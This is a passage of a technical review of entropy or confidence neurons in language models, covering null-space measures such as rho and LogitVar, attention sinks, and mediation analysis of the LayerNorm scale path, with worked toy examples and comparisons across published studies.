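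To measure how much of a neuron's output goes into the effective null space, Stolfo and colleagues project its output weights onto the bottom $k$ singular vectors. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $V_0$,

$$\rho = \frac{\|V_0^\top\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}$$

Rho is 1 if the neuron writes only into the null space and 0 if it writes only outside it. Rho is a ratio of lengths, so its square is the share of squared length that lies in the null space. If rho is 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length is there.

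Even a random direction has some component in the bottom $k$ dimensions. Its squared length is spread evenly, on average, over all $n$ dimensions, so the expected share in the bottom $k$ is $k/n$ and the typical rho is about $\sqrt{k/n}$. For GPT-2 Small this is $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. About two thirds of random directions would have a rho between 0.10 and 0.15, and the highest of 3,072 of them, one for each neuron in the final layer, would be about 0.22. A rho of 0.9 is therefore far higher than chance would produce, but a rho of 0.2 might be due to chance.

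### When the spectrum has no clear drop

For LLaMA2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues set $k$ to 40, about 1% of the model's 4,096 dimensions, which makes the chance level about 0.10. They used the bottom 1% for other models too.

A cutoff at a fixed percentage of directions is harder to justify than one at a sharp drop in the singular values. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, plots the singular values of LLaMA2 13B and describes those of the 7B and 70B models as similar. One very large value is followed by a long tail that declines only at the very end. In the ten models that Xu studied (seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models), the values fall smoothly into the bottom 5%. The largest value in that band is within 0.3% of the next one up in every model. The band as a whole is also well above zero. Its mean squared singular value is 31% to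 41% of the average over all directions, so a random write into the band would move the logits roughly 60% as far as an equally long write in a random direction of the whole space.

Rho depends partly on the choice of $k$, because no sharp drop in the singular values marks the boundary. Rho never falls as $k$ grows, since each extra direction adds a square to the numerator. If a neuron in GPT-2 Small has 30% of its squared length in the bottom 12 directions and another 30% in the next 28, its rho is 0.55 with $k = 12$ and 0.77 with $k = 40$. But the ratio of rho to its random level falls from 4.4 to 3.4.

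Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) used $k = 40$ for GPT-2 in *Context Copying Modulation*, more than three times the value Stolfo and colleagues chose for the same model.

| Work | Model | k | Width | Chance level of rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 12 | 768 | 0.125 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | 40 | 768 | 0.23 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | LLaMA2 7B | 40 | 4,096 | 0.10 |
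| Tighidet and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 96 | 4,096 | 0.15 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5 | 48 | 2,048 | 0.15 |
| Cancedda | LLaMA2 13B | 256 | 5,120 | 0.22 |

Tighidet and colleagues say they start the null space at a sharp drop in the singular values. But their $k$ is exactly the same share of the width, 2.34%, in four models from four different families. A fixed percentage seems a more likely explanation than four separate drops that happen to fall at the same share of the width.

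Raw values of rho from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Dividing by the chance level and computing rho for several values of $k$ both help somewhat. Neither fixes the more basic problem that rho counts a direction just inside the boundary the same as one with a singular value of zero, and a direction just outside it the same as the strongest direction.

### LogitVar and the uniform push

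LogitVar needs no boundary. It goes back to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which examined how a neuron's alignment with the unembedding varies across the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{r}_t\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}}{\|\mathbf{r}_t\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}\|}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$ and the variance runs over all tokens. The fraction is the cosine between the row and the output weights. A neuron that raises some tokens and lowers others has a high LogitVar, while a neuron with nearly the same cosine for every token has a low one.

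The two measures are closely related. If the unembedding is centred and all its rows have the same length, then, with $c_i$ for the cosine between $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$,

$$\mathrm{LogitVar} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2 c_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}, \qquad \rho^2 = \sum_{i\,>\,n-k} c_i^2$$

LogitVar weights each direction by its squared singular value, whereas rho gives the bottom $k$ directions a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. Under the same assumptions, a random direction has an expected LogitVar of $1/n$, or about 0.0013 in GPT-2 Small. The relation is approximate because the rows of a real unembedding matrix differ in length.

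When the unembedding is not centred, a neuron can have a low LogitVar for two reasons. Its cosines may all be close to zero, as when it writes to the null space, or all close to some other number, in which case it pushes every logit in the same direction. Adding exactly the same amount to every logit has no direct effect on the softmax output, and writing to the null space has no direct effect on the logits themselves, but both can still change the LayerNorm scale.

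Centring the unembedding removes this difference by turning any direction with an exactly uniform effect on the logits into an exact null direction. Whether rho includes such a direction may therefore depend on whether the researcher centred the matrix first. Stolfo and colleagues centred it, but Cancedda did not. A direction with the same cosine to every token's row still does not have an exactly uniform effect, because the logits of tokens with longer rows change more.

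LogitVar and rho both divide by the norm of the output weights, so a neuron with tiny output weights can score as well as one with large weights, even though it can hardly change the LayerNorm scale. Stolfo and colleagues therefore also looked for a large norm. Tighidet and colleagues dropped that criterion because the neurons with low LogitVar and high rho in Llama-3-8B had smaller norms than other neurons. Their selection therefore contains neurons that write in the right directions but perhaps too weakly to matter.

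Both measures can also overlook a neuron that affects only a few tokens. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 Small has a cosine of 0.5 with ten tokens and zero with the others. It would affect those ten strongly, but its LogitVar would be only 0.00005, far below the chance level. Its direction would also have a small singular value, so the neuron could have a high rho. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* finds such neurons, which promote or suppress a small group of related tokens, by using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

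### Attention sinks

Components other than final-layer neurons also use these directions. Cancedda called the bottom 5% of singular vectors the "dark" subspace and investigated what LLaMA2 models use it for. One possibility was that components simply write useless output there, where it does no harm.

The experiment used 405 English prompts totaling 13,268 tokens. Cancedda divided the singular vectors into twenty bands of 5%, removed some of the bands from the residual stream after one layer at a time, and measured the loss. Removing the dark subspace in the early layers of LLaMA2 13B raised the loss a great deal, which is evidence that the subspace holds more than noise. When Cancedda filtered only the output of the MLP in layer 3, the loss stayed high until the darkest band was restored.

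Attention sinks, which Xiao and colleagues described in 2023, help explain why models use directions the unembedding barely reads. An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when no position holds useful information. Heads often put the excess weight on the first token, which marks the start of the text. Since a head copies content from wherever it attends, the content at that position should interfere with the prediction as little as possible. In LLaMA2 13B, the layer 3 MLP adds a very long vector at the first position, almost entirely in directions the unembedding barely reads, and it stays there until the last few layers remove it.

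Cancedda tested this account by swapping the filtered components between different texts instead of deleting them. The first token cannot attend to anything after it, so its residual stream is identical in every text and the swap leaves it unchanged. All other positions receive components from the wrong text. With the swap, the sharp rise in loss from removing the darkest band disappeared. It came back when Cancedda filtered only the first position. A third test kept the dark band and, after layer 12, removed the 25% of directions just above it, which raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

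Together these tests are good evidence that sinks are the main use of the dark subspace in LLaMA2 models. Cancedda notes that other model families may handle sinks differently and that the text sample was small. The sink and the entropy neurons need not interfere with each other, because the sink's content is at the first position and is mostly gone by the end of the network.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found further signals in these directions. They examined an existing sparse autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, just before the unembedding, and looked for features aligned with the last 10 singular directions of the unembedding. Fewer than 1% of the features qualified. Three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, which is unusual because sparse autoencoders are meant to produce rarely active features. Removing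 some of them from the residual stream changed the output entropy much more than removing random features did. Freezing the RMSNorm scale greatly reduced the change for the feature with the largest effect. Others had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues speculate that these might track attention sinks.

### Small changes in the logits, large changes in the prediction

Attention sinks cannot explain all of Cancedda's results. As Xu points out, removing the dark band after the final layers also raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size, and no attention head comes after the final layer. So at that point the band must affect the prediction through the LayerNorm scale or directly through the logits.

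Xu tested the direct path in the ten models mentioned above. For 1,024 passages of web text per model, Xu replaced the part of the final residual stream in the bottom 5% of directions with its average, holding the scale fixed, and compared the effects with those of random changes of the same length. The replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, as the singular values imply, but it altered the predicted probabilities (measured by KL divergence) and raised the loss several times as much. It also changed the most probable token in 25% to 48% of the passages, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes.

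The reason is that singular values count all tokens equally and the softmax does not. For a small write of length $\ell$ along $\mathbf{v}_i$, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell s_i}{\sigma}\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}_p(\mathbf{q}_i)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of the pattern's entries weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. With equal weights, every centred pattern would have the same variance, 1 divided by the size of the vocabulary. But suppose GPT-2 Small gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and their entries in $\mathbf{q}_i$ differ by 0.02. The weighted variance is then 0.0001, about five times the equal-weight value, which makes up for a singular value less than half as large.

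Xu found that likely tokens tend to differ along the weakest directions. If the difference between the unembedding rows of the two most probable tokens pointed in a random direction, about 5% of its squared length would lie in the bottom band, but the actual share was several times that. However, a tenth of the passages accounted for most of the excess loss, and the median passage had hardly any.

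*HARP* (2025) detects hallucinations by splitting the hidden state into a "semantic" part and a "reasoning" part and using only the "reasoning" part, which lies in the bottom 5% of the unembedding's singular directions. When Xu removed that part in Llama-3.1-8B, the original top token stayed first in 47% of passages, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length. The detector may still work well, but the "reasoning" directions clearly also help determine the next token.

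Xu's result does not contradict what Stolfo and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Xu did not study GPT-2, whose bottom 12 singular values are much closer to zero, and replaced everything in the band at once rather than the output of single neurons. But in models with a smooth spectrum, a neuron with a high rho can still act through the direct path to change which of the two most likely tokens ranks higher. To rule this out, one can ablate the neuron with the scale frozen; its weights alone are not enough.

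## Measuring how much of a neuron's effect runs through normalization

One can measure how much each path contributes to a neuron's effect on real text by blocking the scale path and seeing how much of the effect remains. Stolfo and colleagues took this design from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Here the cause is a neuron's activation, the intermediate variable is the scale, and the outcome is the loss.

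### The procedure

Let $\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}, \sigma)$ be the loss at one position when the final residual stream is $\mathbf{x}$ and the model divides it by $\sigma$. If $y$ is the token that came next,

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}, \sigma) = -\ln\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W_U\,\mathbf{x}}{\sigma} + \mathbf{b}\right)_{\!y}$$

In an ordinary run, $\sigma$ is the scale of $\mathbf{x}$, but a researcher can substitute any other value. The measurement for neuron $i$ then goes as follows.

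1. Run the model on a sample of text and store $\mathbf{x}$, $\sigma$ and the activation $n_i$ at every position.
2. Average the activation over the sample to get $\bar n_i$.
3. Mean-ablate the neuron, which gives $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$, and compute the new scale $\sigma'$.
4. Compute the loss after the ablation twice, once with $\sigma'$ and once with the stored $\sigma$.
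5. Average the absolute changes in loss over all positions:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}', \sigma') - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}, \sigma)\big|, \qquad \mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{LN}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}', \sigma) - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}, \sigma)\big|$$

The LayerNorm share is $1 - \mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{LN}}/\mathrm{TE}$, where $\mathrm{TE}$ is the total effect and $\mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{LN}}$ is the frozen-scale effect. It equals 1 if the neuron has no effect once the scale is frozen, and 0 if freezing the scale leaves the average size of the effect unchanged. It cannot exceed 1, because the frozen-scale effect is never negative, but it has no lower limit.

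Mediation analysis also offers a more obvious measure of the scale path, the indirect effect. It leaves the neuron's output in place and changes only the scale:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}, \sigma') - \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}, \sigma)\big|$$

Stolfo and colleagues decided against selecting neurons by the size of their indirect effect alone, because a neuron with large output weights can have large indirect and direct effects at once, for instance if it strongly promotes one token. They were looking for neurons that have little effect except through the LayerNorm scale, and in those neurons the indirect effect is a high share of the total effect.

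The share is better at detecting entropy neurons than at measuring the size of the scale path. At each position, the total change in loss is the frozen-scale change plus the further change from letting the scale vary. By the triangle inequality, TE can exceed $\mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{LN}}$ by at most the average size of that further change. So a share of 0.8 means that the scale path's average effect is at least 80% of the total effect. A low share doesn't set an upper limit on the scale path's effect, because that effect may be large and the direct path's effect just as large.

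Stolfo and colleagues freeze only the denominator of LayerNorm and still subtract the new mean. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines attention heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when others are ablated, and compares freezing only the denominator of every LayerNorm with freezing the mean as well. The score for identifying the known backup heads, where 1 is perfect, was 0.941 with nothing frozen, 0.983 with the denominators frozen, and 0.978 with both frozen, so freezing the means too made little difference in that study. It makes no difference for a final-layer neuron with centred output weights, because ablating the neuron does not change the mean.

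The scale can also be frozen when computing gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) treats $\sigma$ as a constant during backpropagation. Its argument is that ablating a component shrinks the residual stream, LayerNorm then amplifies the other components, and an ordinary gradient includes this compensation and so understates the component's importance. With $\sigma$ frozen, one backward pass approximates the frozen-scale effects of all neurons. Estimating the scale path from gradients too would be risky. If a neuron's write is small and orthogonal to the rest of the residual stream, the change in scale depends on the square of its activation, so the gradient predicts twice the change that ablation actually causes.

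### The first test

Stolfo and colleagues first applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small, on 25,600 tokens (100 passages of 256) from C4, a corpus of web text. They compared six neurons, chosen for their large output weights and low LogitVar, with 100 randomly chosen ones. The total and frozen-scale effects hardly differed for the random neurons but differed substantially for the six, and in some cases the frozen-scale effect was only a small fraction of the total.

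The selection used only the weights, so it did not guarantee this result. But the random neurons are a fairly easy comparison. A neuron with small output weights barely changes the scale, whatever direction it writes in, so its share would probably be low anyway. Neurons with equally large weights and a high LogitVar would be a stricter control. Stolfo and colleagues also computed the share for every final-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, including any such neurons.

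They also measured the share in other model families, where it varies considerably. These measurements used less text, with 12,800 tokens for GPT-2 Medium and Phi-2 and 7,680 for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B. A neuron that fires on one token in a thousand would fire about eight times in 7,680 tokens, so its measured effects would depend heavily on those few positions.

### When the two paths oppose each other

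The three-token model shows how the share can mislead. Suppose a neuron adds $\mathbf{e}_1 + 6\mathbf{e}_3$ to a residual stream that otherwise equals $4\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2$. Nearly all of this write lies in the null direction $\mathbf{e}_3$, and its rho is $6/\sqrt{37}$, or about 0.99. The small remainder, $\mathbf{e}_1$, promotes token A.

With the neuron active, the residual stream is $5\mathbf{e}_1 + 2\mathbf{e}_2 + 6\mathbf{e}_3$ and the scale is 4.03. Zero ablation removes the write and lowers the scale to 2.24. If A is the correct token, the losses are:

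| Run | Scale used | Logits of A, B, C | Probability of A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 4.03 | 2.48, 0.99, 0 | 0.76 | 0.270 |
| Ablated, scale frozen | 4.03 | 1.98, 0.99, 0 | 0.66 | 0.411 |
| Ablated, scale recomputed | 2.24 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.84 | 0.178 |

The total effect is 0.091 and the frozen-scale effect is 0.141, so the share is −0.55. With the scale frozen, removing the write to $\mathbf{e}_1$ raises the loss by 0.141, and letting the scale fall then lowers it by 0.233. The scale path is therefore the larger of the two, though someone who looked only at the share would conclude that normalization hardly matters for this neuron. The paths partly cancel, so the total is smaller than either.

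The indirect effect here is 0.193, the change in loss when the scale falls from 4.03 to 2.24 while the write to $\mathbf{e}_1$ stays in place. If the scale falls by the same amount after the write has been removed, the loss changes by 0.233.

The choice of outcome matters as well. For the same neuron and the same ablation, the share depends on which token comes next, and it changes again if the outcome is entropy or the KL divergence of the ablated prediction from the original one:

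| Outcome | Total effect | Frozen-scale effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, if A comes next | 0.091 | 0.141 | −0.55 |
| Loss, if B comes next | 0.209 | 0.355 | −0.70 |
| Loss, if C comes next | 1.006 | 0.355 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.173 | 0.151 | 0.13 |
| KL divergence | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.21 |

The direct and scale paths can oppose each other even when the share is positive. If C comes next, ablating the neuron lowers the loss by 0.355 through the direct path and raises it by 1.361 through the scale path. The share is 0.65, which on its own would suggest only that the neuron works mostly through normalization.

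Negative shares also occur in a related measurement on real models. Stolfo and colleagues used the same procedure with a different intermediate variable, the component of the logits along a direction that represents how common each token is. After ablating a neuron, they reset that component to its original value and computed the loss again. Some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B had markedly negative shares. They interpret this in the same way, as a sign that the effect through the frequency direction counteracts the rest of the neuron's effect.

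### Absolute and signed changes

Averaging absolute changes hides this kind of opposition, but averaging signed changes in loss would be worse. As derived earlier, a small change in the inverse temperature changes the loss in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[z] - z_y$, the gap between the average logit and the correct token's logit. This gap averages to zero if the next tokens occur at the rates the model predicts. So in a well-calibrated model, the signed effect of small changes through the scale path would average almost to zero, even for a neuron that strongly affects confidence at every position.

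It is better to keep the signs at each position and average later. One can then report how often the frozen-scale change and the further change from the scale have opposite signs, along with the average size of each. These figures can be calculated from the three losses already measured, so the model doesn't need to be run again.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked with signed changes from the start. They studied attention heads and took the logit of the correct token as the outcome. If a head can affect the output only through the final normalization and unembedding, then, leaving out the bias, ablating it changes that logit by

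$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) z + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta z_{\text{frozen}}$$

where $\Delta z_{\text{frozen}}$ is the change with the scale frozen. This is the split from earlier with the order reversed, so that the scale changes first. In the worked example, the first term raises A's logit by 1.99 and the second lowers it by 0.89, which gives an increase of 1.10.

Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, the finding that ablating a head often does less damage than its direct effect on the logits would suggest. LayerNorm accounts for some of this, though they had expected later heads and MLPs to explain nearly all of it. When the scale falls after an ablation, LayerNorm amplifies the remaining logits, which makes up for part of the loss without any other component responding.

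Logits are a convenient outcome to measure because the split is exact, but a token's logit can fall while its probability rises, as happened with token B in the three-token model. Centring the logits, as Rushing and Nanda do, does not prevent this. For entropy neurons, entropy is the most natural outcome to measure, and the loss shows whether the change in spread improved the predictions.

### What replaces the activation

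The choice of ablation directly affects the scale. Rushing and Nanda compared three methods on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. The heads and MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so the head's output passes through only the final normalization. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, zero ablation always lowered the scale, and mean ablation lowered it 98.75% of the time. Resample ablation, which substitutes the head's output from an unrelated text, lowered it 90.66% of the time. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

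For a neuron, the algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the residual stream without the neuron's contribution. The squared scale is then a quadratic function of the activation $n$. Averaged over the sample, mean ablation lowers the squared scale by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(n)\,|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(n,\ \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}})}{d}$$

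and zero ablation lowers it by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[n^2]\,|\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}|^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[n\;\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}]}{d}$$

Mean ablation has no effect on a neuron whose activation is the same everywhere, however much that neuron raises the normalization scale. Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons of this type before anyone had linked them to entropy, and speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. Mean ablation cannot test that idea. Zero ablation can, but it may push the residual stream to a length that never occurs in normal operation, and Rushing and Nanda advise either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm while using it.

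Mean ablation raises a neuron's activation at positions where the neuron is less active than average. For an entropy neuron, this makes the prediction less confident. The absolute changes in TE combine these positions with those where ablation lowers the activation. Clipped ablation avoids this, but its averages include many exact zeros and are not comparable with those from mean ablation.

Freezing the scale can also put the model in an unnatural state, because the vector that reaches the unembedding no longer has its usual length. This is harmless at the final LayerNorm because the unembedding is linear. Freezing an earlier LayerNorm would give the next attention or MLP layer inputs of unusual size, and its output might then change in ways that have little to do with the neuron.

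### Ratios of small numbers

The share is a ratio, so it becomes unreliable when the total effect is tiny. A neuron with a total effect of 0.0002 and a frozen-scale effect of 0.0003 has a share of −0.5, though both effects are negligible. The total can also be tiny when a neuron has a substantial direct effect, if its effect through normalization cancels it. The parallel write $2\mathbf{e}_1 + \mathbf{e}_2$ from the three-token model has a total effect of exactly zero and, with A as the correct token, a frozen-scale effect of 0.155, so its share is undefined.

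Averaging effects across tokens before dividing them helps avoid extreme ratios. Rushing and Nanda instead divided LayerNorm's contribution to self-repair by the head's direct effect on each token, then averaged the ratios. Some ratios were so extreme that the plain average was useless. After they kept only the tokens with the largest direct effects and clipped every ratio to between 0 and 100%, the average was around 30% in many layers. As they point out, clipping changes what the average means. The clipped average would also be 30% if the ratio were above 100% on 30% of tokens and negative on the rest. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of self-repair, but the calculation supports their other description, a share of the head's direct effect. They ask readers to treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

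Stolfo and colleagues averaged both effects over all tokens before dividing, which avoids most of these extremes. Baroni and colleagues also divided averages when they compared two attribution methods, because the error and the effect did not rise and fall together across samples.

Researchers in medicine and psychology have long used a similar ratio, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, called the "proportion mediated". *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a scoping review, advises against using it in samples under 500, when the paths oppose each other, or when the underlying effects are too small to matter. *manymome*, a software package for mediation analysis, computes the proportion only if all the paths have the same sign. In the simulations of *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, the proportion's bias did not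 fall steadily as sample sizes grew from 10 to 1,000.

*Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports an estimated total effect of −0.0019 and an indirect effect of −0.0033 for one liver enzyme. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174%, but the study's own estimate, from averaging over many simulated draws, was 38%, with a 95% interval from −66% to 77%.

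The share of an effect that runs through an intermediate variable is much easier to measure in a language model than in a medical study. The researcher sets the activation and the scale directly and can compute every loss exactly, so the only uncertainty comes from the choice of text. But the share is still hard to interpret without the two effects used to calculate it, so it would be sensible to report both. It would also be sensible to leave out neurons whose total effect is below some minimum, and to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole passages, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

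### Separating normalization from the null space

Entropy neurons are usually said to act by changing the LayerNorm scale, and to change it by writing into the unembedding's effective null space. The share of a neuron's effect that runs through normalization tests only the first claim, because it counts any change in scale, including one caused by writing along a direction that strongly affects the logits. Rho concerns only the second claim, and it is computed from the weights rather than from the neuron's effects.

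The algebra suggests a way to test both claims together. What follows is a proposed design, not a published experiment. Split the output weights into their null-space part and the rest,

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{null}} = V_0V_0^\top\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathbf{w}_{\text{rest}} = \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{null}}$$

and ablate each part separately, with the scale frozen and with the scale recomputed. This gives four numbers. For the neuron that adds $\mathbf{e}_1 + 6\mathbf{e}_3$, with A as the correct token, the changes in loss are:

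| Part removed | Scale frozen | Scale recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space part, $6\mathbf{e}_3$ | 0 | −0.146 |
| Rest, $\mathbf{e}_1$ | +0.141 | +0.110 |
| Whole neuron, for comparison | +0.141 | −0.091 |

The null-space part has no direct path, so its direct effect is zero. In a real model that effect would not be exactly zero, and it might be large in models like those Xu studied, where the bottom directions can still change which token is most likely. The −0.146 is the effect the usual account predicts. The remaining part of the neuron acts mainly through the direct path, but removing it also lowers the scale slightly, which causes the small gap between 0.141 and 0.110.

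Because the two parts are orthogonal, their effects on the squared scale add up exactly. Removing the null-space part lowers the squared scale by 9, removing the rest lowers it by 2.25, and removing both lowers it by 11.25. The null-space part therefore accounts for 80% of the change. The changes in loss don't add up this way, because each part's effect on the loss depends on the scale, which the other part also affects. The separate changes in loss, −0.146 and +0.110, sum to −0.036, but removing both parts changes the loss by −0.091.

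Like rho, the four numbers depend on $k$. In GPT-2 Small, small changes in $k$ around 12 should have little effect on them. In a model with a smooth spectrum, the numbers may shift gradually with $k$, in which case there is no clear sense in which the neuron uses a null space.

### Factors instead of differences

Splitting a change into two factors avoids the choice of order that splitting it into two terms always requires. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used factors to find out how tiny transformers combine pieces of evidence.

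They trained 45 models with two layers and a width of 16 on groups of three tokens, which represent a binary cause and two effects in random order. Each effect matches the cause with a probability $p$ of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. After one effect, the correct log-odds for the cause are $\lambda = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or 1.39 when $p$ is 0.8. A second effect that agrees with the first doubles them. The attention layer averages the two tokens instead of adding them, so the residual stream just after it indicates which value of the cause is likelier but not how many effects support it. The doubling must happen later in the model.

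The log-odds are the difference between two logits. Apart from a constant bias, this difference is $N/\sigma$, where $N$ is the numerator from the residual stream and the unembedding. The gain from one effect to two is therefore

$$F = \underbrace{\frac{N_2}{N_1}}_{F_w} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}}_{F_\sigma}, \qquad \ln F = \ln F_w + \ln F_\sigma$$

An exact doubling would make $\ln F$ equal to 0.69. Mohammadpour and Franke found that the scale factor accounts for most of the gain. The models represent the cause and the two effects as three vectors that sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third. A second effect therefore shortens the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. Because the reported factors use averages over many sequences, $F_\sigma$ also reflects any correlation between $N$ and the scale.

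For one context per model, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld the training examples in which the cause follows both effects. In that context, the squared scale fell only 67% as much as in the others, and the log-odds fell short of $2\lambda$. To find where the shortfall came from, they expanded the squared scale into the variances of five components' outputs and the covariances between them. The variances were nearly the same as in the other contexts, but the covariances differed, so the components' output vectors had about the usual length but lined up differently with each other. For a single neuron, such covariances correspond to the term $\mathbf{x}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the formula for the new scale.

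An intervention by Mohammadpour and Franke supports this account. They added a fixed vector to the residual stream after the attention layer, in the direction that represents belief about the cause. This vector changed the log-odds more after two effects than after one, and the ratio between the two changes was close to the ratio of the scales.

The same factoring works for a neuron ablation. In the worked example, ablating the neuron reduces the numerator of A's lead over B from 6 to 4, which multiplies the lead by 0.67. It also reduces the scale from 4.03 to 2.24, which multiplies the lead by 1.80. Together, these changes increase the lead from 1.49 to 1.79, a factor of 1.20. The logarithms of the two factors, −0.41 and 0.59, add up to 0.18, and their opposite signs show that the two paths have opposing effects.

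The method applies in fewer cases than the share. A researcher has to choose a pair of tokens and subtract the bias from their logit difference, and the logarithm is undefined if the ablation reverses the sign of what remains. The method also describes a logit difference rather than the loss, which depends on every token in the vocabulary. But the scale factor is the same for all pairs of tokens at a position, so a researcher can compute it once and compare it across neurons, regardless of how they affect individual logits.

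## Entropy neurons and what they do to predictions

Researchers came across entropy neurons before they had a way to split a neuron's effect into two paths. In 2023 the neurons were just puzzling, because they had large output weights but little visible effect on the output. It took two more studies to connect them to the LayerNorm scale.

### From a guess to a mechanism

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) built a tool that draws GPT-2's computation as a graph, with the most active neurons as nodes. In these graphs, they noticed that some MLP neurons seemed to be active every time. To check this, they ran GPT-2 Medium on 100 factual prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". In each of the last six layers, at least one of the layer's 4,096 neurons ranked among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts.

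These neurons had unusually large output weights. To see which tokens they promoted, Katz and Belinkov passed the output weights alone through the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, which gives a probability for every token. The probabilities were closer to uniform than those for other neurons. LayerNorm sets every vector to the same length, so the difference must come from the direction of the output weights, not their size. In hindsight, this was an early sign of directions that have little effect on the logits when passed through the unembedding.

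Katz and Belinkov guessed that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream, and named them regularization neurons. They did not intervene on any neuron, which they list as a limitation. Their prompts were also a narrow sample, because GPT-2 Medium correctly completes only about 8% of the source dataset. A neuron that is always active on short factual sentences may have widely varying activations on other text.

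*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found the same kind of neuron by looking at weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that keeps large weights is probably useful. Most of the large-weight neurons in a retrained GPT-2 Medium were uninteresting, and many simply fired on the token that marks the start of a text. But neuron 23.945 (neuron 945 in layer 23, counting layers from zero), which had the 15th largest norm, had an effect on the logits that varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron in the model.

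Gurnee and colleagues suspected that this neuron acts through LayerNorm. They fixed its activation at increasingly large values and compared the results with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The scale and the entropy rose together, while neuron 22.2882, which writes in nearly the opposite direction, lowered both. The rank of the correct token hardly changed. The loss could go up or down, depending on whether the model had been too confident or not confident enough. A retrained GPT-2 Small contained an even more striking pair of opposing neurons.

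The 20 random neurons are a weak control because Gurnee and colleagues excluded the tenth of neurons with the largest weights and the tenth with the lowest logit variance. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of large weights from the effect of their direction. A neuron with equally large weights in an ordinary direction would also raise the scale, though it would probably change the ranking of the tokens too. Gurnee and colleagues also note that fixing an activation at a high value shows what a neuron can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary text.

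Stolfo and colleagues filled both gaps. The ablations described earlier use natural activations, and the effective null space explains how a neuron can have large weights and almost no direct effect. In GPT-2 Small, the final-layer neurons that wrote most into the null space also had the largest LayerNorm shares. In LLaMA2 7B, they ablated final-layer neurons on 4,000 tokens and recorded the change in entropy and how often the most likely token changed. Ablating one group, whose effect depended on LayerNorm, changed the entropy but rarely changed the most likely token. Some later papers, including the one by Baroni and colleagues, call these confidence neurons.

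### When less confidence helps

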